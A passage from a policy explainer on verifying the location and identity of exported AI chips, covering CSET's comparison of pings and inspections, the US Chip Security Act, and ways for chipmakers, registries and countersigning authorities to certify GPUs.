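Only pings and visits met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Much of the problem with them also appeared in the Supermicro case, since an owner who can stage a building to fool auditors can also stage one to fool a camera.

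The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that physical inspections did not find more per dollar than pings in any scenario. The result is striking given how many of the inputs are uncertain, but every scenario uses the same basic model of how smugglers behave. If copying keys became cheap, the ping system would find few of the chips that mattered most.

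CSET calls the total cost feasible but non-trivial. IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That estimate is plausible for the technical system, because landmark servers are ordinary computers and the GPUs already have keys. Investigating thousands of leads in dozens of countries would cost much more, and CSET recommends inspections as a necessary supplement to pings.

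The researchers also think the debate has paid too little attention to the method's limits. Voltgrid News reports that they put its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. At that precision, a regulator couldn't tell whether a GPU in Johor had moved across the strait to Singapore, which would need a different licence. A chip that is switched off can't respond to a ping. CSET therefore expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but doesn't claim they would prevent it. Feldgoise says nobody can know how many smugglers the extra expense would deter.

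For these reasons, CSET advises against immediately requiring one technology by law. BIS would at first let each company choose any method that met the four criteria. After a trial period, it could require whichever worked best. A certified third party would run the landmark servers, so no company would check its own sales.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress would require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the Senate bill covers export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, which contain advanced AI chips and computers that use them. Each product would need a "chip security mechanism" before export,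 and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within one year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a mechanism for reliably verifying whether a product has gone illegally to a destination of concern. This requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027.

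The text covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A GPU that was already abroad and stayed with its owner would apparently be exempt, but a resale like the one in Johor would bring it under the law. The regulator would still have to find out about the resale.

Companies might satisfy the law without using the chip's certificate. Its definition of a mechanism includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and specifically allows periodic audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections of facilities, assurances from companies, and pings. These options differ greatly in strength. An assurance from a dishonest buyer is worthless, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly prepared for audits they knew were coming. Rehman, who writes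 as a layperson, points out that "periodic" doesn't require surprise visits, and that an owner with notice of an inspection can arrange what the inspectors see.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Negotiators were considering it along with two other chip security bills, and Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill in December. On 30 November, according to Voltgrid News, lawmakers were still weighing the proposal.

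### Is it feasible?

Supporters argue that the bill requires little and lets companies choose how to comply. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for the bill, notes that data centres with no internet connection could use on-site audits instead of pings. It also rejects the charge that location checks are spyware, because a ping reveals a chip's approximate region but not the customer's data, models or computations. It adds that chip operators already collect much more detailed information, such as each GPU's temperature and power consumption.

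The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) had argued soon after the bill's introduction that location tracking was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill and once designed chips as a physicist, says that Nvidia takes a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing but had reacted to the technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's requests for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could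 Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

Foster has an interest in the answer, and his account of a private conversation would be weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's announcement 18 days later supports it. Nvidia will soon require a location tool at cloud providers across the world, so it can hardly maintain that such tools are infeasible, at least for its newest GPUs. It is still fair to call the method "untested" against a determined owner. Nvidia's customers have so far installed the software voluntarily, so they are the least likely to have tried to cheat it. CSET's trial period would be a sensible way to find out how well the method resists cheating, provided that BIS also paid people to attack the system.

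Foster intends to go further in 2027, with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the GPU could connect. In May 2025 he told Reuters about a similar plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters said would be more complex than verifying locations. The smuggler in Shenzhen can now use a GPU while keeping it hidden from every verifier, but a GPU that needed a current licence to run would be useless unless its owner requested one. The licensing system could identify the GPU from its existing certificate, but Nvidia would have to add a lock that stops unlicensed GPUs from running, because a GPU can still run ordinary programs after Nvidia revokes its certificate.

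## Can a chipmaker serve as the identity authority for regulators?

A chipmaker can reasonably serve as the identity authority for a regulator in its own country, because the regulator can inspect the company's records and punish it for false ones. It is a much weaker choice for an international agreement, because the other side would have to trust a foreign company that sells the chips and must obey its own government. Other bodies could take over most of the record-keeping and add their own signatures, but they would still rely on the chipmaker for the silicon and the secret inside it.

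### What the vendor alone controls

Nvidia, AMD and Intel each control four things about the identities of their chips:

| What the vendor controls | How it could misuse this | How an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices get certificates | Certify a key that isn't in any chip, or leave a real chip uncertified | Compare certificates with an independent count of chips |
| The list of certificates issued | Leave entries out | Find a valid certificate that isn't on the list |
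| The reference values | Approve firmware that sends false reports | Examine the firmware, if the vendor publishes it |
| The status answers | Revoke an honest owner's chip, or call a stolen key "good" | Compare the vendor's signed answers with other evidence |

An owner could use a false certificate to pretend that a missing chip is still in place, or use an uncertified chip to hide computing power.

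### No public log

None of the three companies is known to publish a count of the certificates it has issued, or a log that would let outsiders count them. Such logs have existed for website certificates for years. In 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for google.com and other domains. Browsers accepted them because DigiNotar's signature was genuine. Google engineers responded by developing certificate transparency, in which authorities submit new certificates to public, append-only logs. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a website's certificate without proof that it was submitted. Domain owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

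Checking that a certificate is in one of these logs takes little computation or data. A log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. To prove that one certificate is among *N*, the log supplies about log₂ *N* hashes. For the roughly 8.5 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had sold by late 2025, that would be 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

A log of chip certificates would expose fewer false certificates than the web's logs do. Google can spot a false certificate for google.com because it knows which ones it requested, but an invented GPU has no owner to check the log. An auditor would have to compare totals. If Nvidia logged 1,000,500 new certificates in a quarter and the factories had finished 1,000,000 GPUs, 500 certificates would need an explanation. Fewer certificates than GPUs would suggest that some GPUs were uncertified. Nvidia doesn't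 make its own chips, so the factory count could come from its manufacturer, TSMC.

Chipmakers might object that a public log would reveal their production volumes to competitors. They could publish entries after a delay, or show the full log only to regulators. AMD would have to log hardware IDs instead of certificates, because it creates a new certificate for each request.

### The case for the vendor

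The vendor is already involved when a chip gets its secret, and it can certify millions of chips at little extra cost. Another authority could link a key to a physical chip by connecting directly to the chip and sending it a nonce, but it would have to do this for every chip. The vendor also has the record of each chip's first sale and runs the services that verifiers query.

A US agency enforcing export licences has legal power over all three companies. It could demand their issuance records, audit their signing equipment and fine them for false entries. Relying on an audited vendor is probably good enough for enforcing export licences, and much faster than building a new authority.

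### The case against

The vendor sells the chips that the regulator wants to control. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes Nvidia as calling chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket". The estimate of over 450,000 smuggled AI chips in 2024 and 2025 equals about 5% of the Hopper and Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had sold by then. The regulator should decide whether that is small enough to tolerate. Nvidia has some reason to be strict, since a scandal could bring tighter export rules, but the company that sells the chips shouldn't be the only one counting how many are smuggled.

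Relying on one vendor also creates a single point of failure. Anyone who stole the key that certifies individual GPUs could create identities that every verifier would accept. The vendor can also end a service for business reasons, as Intel did when it closed its older attestation service in April 2025.

The vendor's government might also order it to cooperate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that the US government could make Intel or AMD disclose the keys of individual machines. It suggests using a national security letter, which demands records and forbids the recipient to reveal the demand, and counts more than 11,000 such letters in 2023. The essay calls this scenario speculative. These letters normally cover limited kinds of customer records, so the government would probably need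 another legal power to obtain signing keys. The technical half of the argument is stronger, because Intel keeps copies of some processors' root keys and AMD can almost certainly calculate its processors' keys.

Recent events have given foreign governments another reason to doubt Nvidia's independence. *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (Ma, 2026) reports that when Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive in November 2026, its board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government. *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that administration officials had offered the company assurances. Neither account suggests that the government has interfered with certificates.

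### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that the H20 could be tracked and turned off remotely. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the summons came about two weeks after the United States let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. The regulator demanded an explanation, as well as supporting evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

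The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, gave two grounds: US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. These are reasons for suspicion, but not evidence that the H20 had either function. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

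Nvidia's security chief, Reber, argues more broadly against built-in controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He compares a chip with a shutdown function to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. His main precedent is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber accepts optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature for finding a lost phone.

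This is a good argument against remote shutdown, because an attacker who took over the mechanism could disable GPUs used by hospitals and power grids as well as smuggled ones. It is much weaker against a signed identity, which gives nobody access to the owner's data and can't switch a GPU off. But Reber's objection to single points of failure applies equally to a system where every verifier depends on Nvidia's root.

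Since the summons, Nvidia has moved closer to what China feared. For GPU-rental companies outside the United States, its location software will no longer be optional in the way Reber described. The software still runs on the customer's machine and reports a location without disabling anything, so it isn't evidence that the regulator was right about the H20. But Nvidia can't easily prove the regulator wrong, because no known test of a finished chip can rule out a hidden function.

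### Why the other side might reject a US root

Imagine an agreement between the United States and China that limits each country's AI computing power. Chinese inspectors visit an American data centre and check its GPUs against Nvidia's root certificate. Every GPU passes, but the inspectors have three reasons to remain unsure:

- Nvidia could have made extra GPUs without certificates for an undeclared site. These would never appear in a count of certified GPUs.
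- Nvidia could have certified keys for an ordinary computer, which would answer for GPUs that had moved elsewhere.
- Nvidia could revoke the certificates of GPUs in China, so that a Chinese operator would seem to be breaking the agreement.

The inspectors would need access to factory records to catch the first trick, but they could catch the second by connecting directly to each GPU. China could guard against the third by insisting that revocations take effect only if both sides agree. American inspectors would have the same worries about Huawei's root, so using each country's own vendors wouldn't solve the problem.

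### Four ways to share the authority

Each of these four arrangements takes some control away from the vendor, but they all still depend on the chip working as the vendor describes and on nobody having kept a copy of its secret.

| Arrangement | What outsiders take over | What else they trust the vendor for |
|---|---|---|
| Registry keyed to vendor identities | Records of owners, sites and banned chips | Each certified key belongs to one real chip |
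| Second certificate | Vouching for a chip or its owner | The vendor's identifier is genuine, unless the second authority has tested the chip |
| Several countersigning roots | The decision to accept a chip | A complete account of the chips it made |
| Third-party verifier | Running the checks | Certificates, revocation data and reference values |

#### A registry keyed to vendor identities

A regulator could use Nvidia's certificate once and then rely on its own records:

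1. An inspector connects directly to the GPU, sends a nonce and checks the signed reply against Nvidia's root.
2. The registry stores the GPU's permanent public key with its owner, licence and site.
3. At later checks, the verifier uses the stored key to check the GPU's attestation certificate, and the attestation key to check its report.

After step 2, Nvidia can't remove the GPU from the registry by revoking its certificate. The regulator would still want to know why Nvidia had revoked it, in case somebody had stolen the key. The scheme works less well for AMD and Intel processors because their certified signing keys change with security updates, and the registry would need a new certificate from the vendor each time.

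Google already runs a small-scale version for some of its servers. Flashbots, an organisation that develops blockchain software, describes a public registry of Google hosts that support Intel's TDX. A customer can take a machine's PPID from its Intel certificate and check with a single web request whether the machine belongs to Google. If an attacker extracts a key from a server outside Google's data centres, that server's PPID won't be in the registry. This registry is separate from Google's internal registry of Titan keys, which outsiders can't query.

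#### A second certificate

Another authority can sign a statement about the same chip without changing the chip. For a GPU, an agency could sign:

Second certificate = Sign(agency's key, GPU's public key ‖ licence ‖ expiry date)

The agency would check this certificate separately, because Nvidia's verifier rejects chains of more than five.

Intel has designed something similar for servers. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. A cloud provider, owner or fleet manager signs it, and Intel does not:

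1. The issuer reads the server's platform instance ID, which Intel includes in certificates for multi-socket servers.
2. The issuer signs the ID together with the owner's name and the dates between which the statement is valid.
3. The server answers a verifier's challenge with an ordinary quote.
4. The verifier checks the quote against Intel's root and the ownership statement against the issuer's root. It accepts the owner's name only if both contain the same ID and the dates are valid.

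The statement has no field for a licence or site, so a regulator would have to define its own version, with a shorter validity period. Intel's tool makes statements valid for five years by default, and the design has no way to revoke a single statement. If an owner sold a server after one year, the old statement could remain valid for four more. A regulator could instead issue 30-day statements and require a new check before each renewal.

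Bronk and colleagues also recommend resetting a server's SGX identity when the server changes owners. The new ID makes the old statements useless, but a dishonest seller would skip the reset.

Intel's tools may also make it easier to identify the processors in a server. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced that the first version could extract processors' registration IDs as well as platform IDs. An agency could therefore require owners to submit these IDs, but it would still need Intel to confirm that they were genuine. According to the essay on permissionless TEEs, nobody has announced an equivalent ownership statement for AMD's SEV-SNP.

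#### Several countersigning roots

An agreement could require signatures from several authorities before a chip counts as registered. Representatives of each authority would watch a chip answer a nonce, compare it with the factory's records, and sign its public key. If there are *n* authorities and a verifier requires *k* signatures, then:

authorities needed to approve a false chip = *k*

authorities needed to block a real chip = *n* − *k* + 1

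| Signatures required, out of three | Needed to approve a false chip | Needed to block a real chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the three signers were Nvidia, a US agency and a Chinese agency, China might reject a two-signature rule, because Nvidia and the US agency could approve a false chip together. Requiring all three signatures would let China block every new American chip. The two-signature rule would be more acceptable if a neutral body replaced Nvidia.

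The extra signatures help only if each authority checks the entries independently. If the other two sign whatever list Nvidia sends them, a false entry will have three valid signatures. Countersigning can't reveal chips that Nvidia never presented, so the authorities would also need the factory count.

#### A third-party verifier

An independent organisation could run the checks and give both the regulator and the owner a signed result. The certified third party that CSET proposes for location checks could also check identities, but it would still get its evidence from the vendors. It could save that evidence so that either side could repeat a disputed check, and keep old revocation lists, which would expose a vendor that quietly changed its answers.

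### Proof of Cloud

The Proof of Cloud alliance combines a registry with a third-party verifier. It links Intel and AMD processor identities to data centres whose physical security its members have checked. Secret Labs, which co-founded the alliance with Phala, Near, Oasis and Nillion, presented it as an additional defence after the 2025 key-extraction attacks. iExec, a later member, lists ten others: Secret Network, Phala Network, Automata, Primus, Nillion, zkP2P, Oasis, Flashbots, zkVerify and Aleph Cloud. Most are blockchain projects that need to trust servers run by strangers.

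Members inspect machines together in what they call a ceremony. The first ceremony, held at the Devconnect conference, covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb (zkVerify, 2025). Participants sent random challenges, checked the machines' TDX quotes as they arrived, and compared hashes of their results. They planned to add a sixth machine within weeks.

A customer can then send a machine's quote to the alliance's server, which checks it and extracts Intel's PPID or AMD's chip ID, according to the Proof of Cloud Alliance's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*. The server looks for the ID on a list of approved machines and a list of revoked ones, and the revoked list takes priority. If the machine passes, the customer gets a signed token with the machine's ID and a timestamp.

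A regulator copying this design would want to change two details. The software can require several members to sign a token together, but by default one server signs alone. The revocation list also ships with the software, so a server running an old copy will approve machines that the alliance has since revoked.

The alliance has put little of its plan into practice. Members describe a public registry that anyone can inspect, but the 2026 essay on permissionless TEEs found no public way to query it. Only human inspection was in operation at the time. The alliance also plans to compare TPM and processor measurements, using Rezabek and colleagues' design, and later to monitor machines continuously.

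Inspecting every processor is also unlikely to scale, according to the essay. A million GPUs, at eight per server, would fill 125,000 servers. If one team could inspect 100 servers a day, ten teams would need 125 working days. A government could do that once, but not every month, so it would have to rely on remote checks between inspections.

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) also warns that a dishonest operator could remove an approved machine from the data centre after its inspection, and that the machine would continue to pass until its approval expired or somebody updated the records. Intel's ownership statements have the same weakness. The alliance's members at least want honest results, because their own products depend on each other's servers. Companies in a chip registry might not want close inspection, so a regulator would need inspectors who don't work for those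 companies.

### What should owners have to reveal?

A registry of every chip's owner and site would be valuable to competitors, thieves and foreign militaries. Bronk and colleagues warn that anyone who receives an ownership statement learns who owns the machine. A regulator needs that information to investigate a seized GPU, and totals by owner and site to notice missing GPUs. Most other people need much less. For example, someone buying a used GPU mainly needs to know whether it is missing or banned, and a public service could answer that without naming the last owner.

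A customer who queries Google's registry learns only whether a machine belongs to Google, which shows that a narrow query can work. Guessing identifiers is as impractical as it is with AMD's certificate service. Ordinary serial numbers often follow a pattern, so a registry that accepted them would be easier to search by guessing. Hashing the serial numbers wouldn't help, because an attacker could hash every likely number and compare the results.

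Countries that don't trust each other could keep their full lists private and still allow spot checks. For each chip, the host country would publish a commitment:

*c* = H(registry entry ‖ random number)

The random number prevents anyone from guessing the entry, and the host can't change the entry later without changing *c*. Inspectors would choose commitments at random, and the host would reveal those entries and show the inspectors the chips. If 1% of a list of 10,000 were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false entry about 95% of the time, and the inspectors would see only 3% of the list. They would still need the manufacturer's production records to find chips that the host had never entered.
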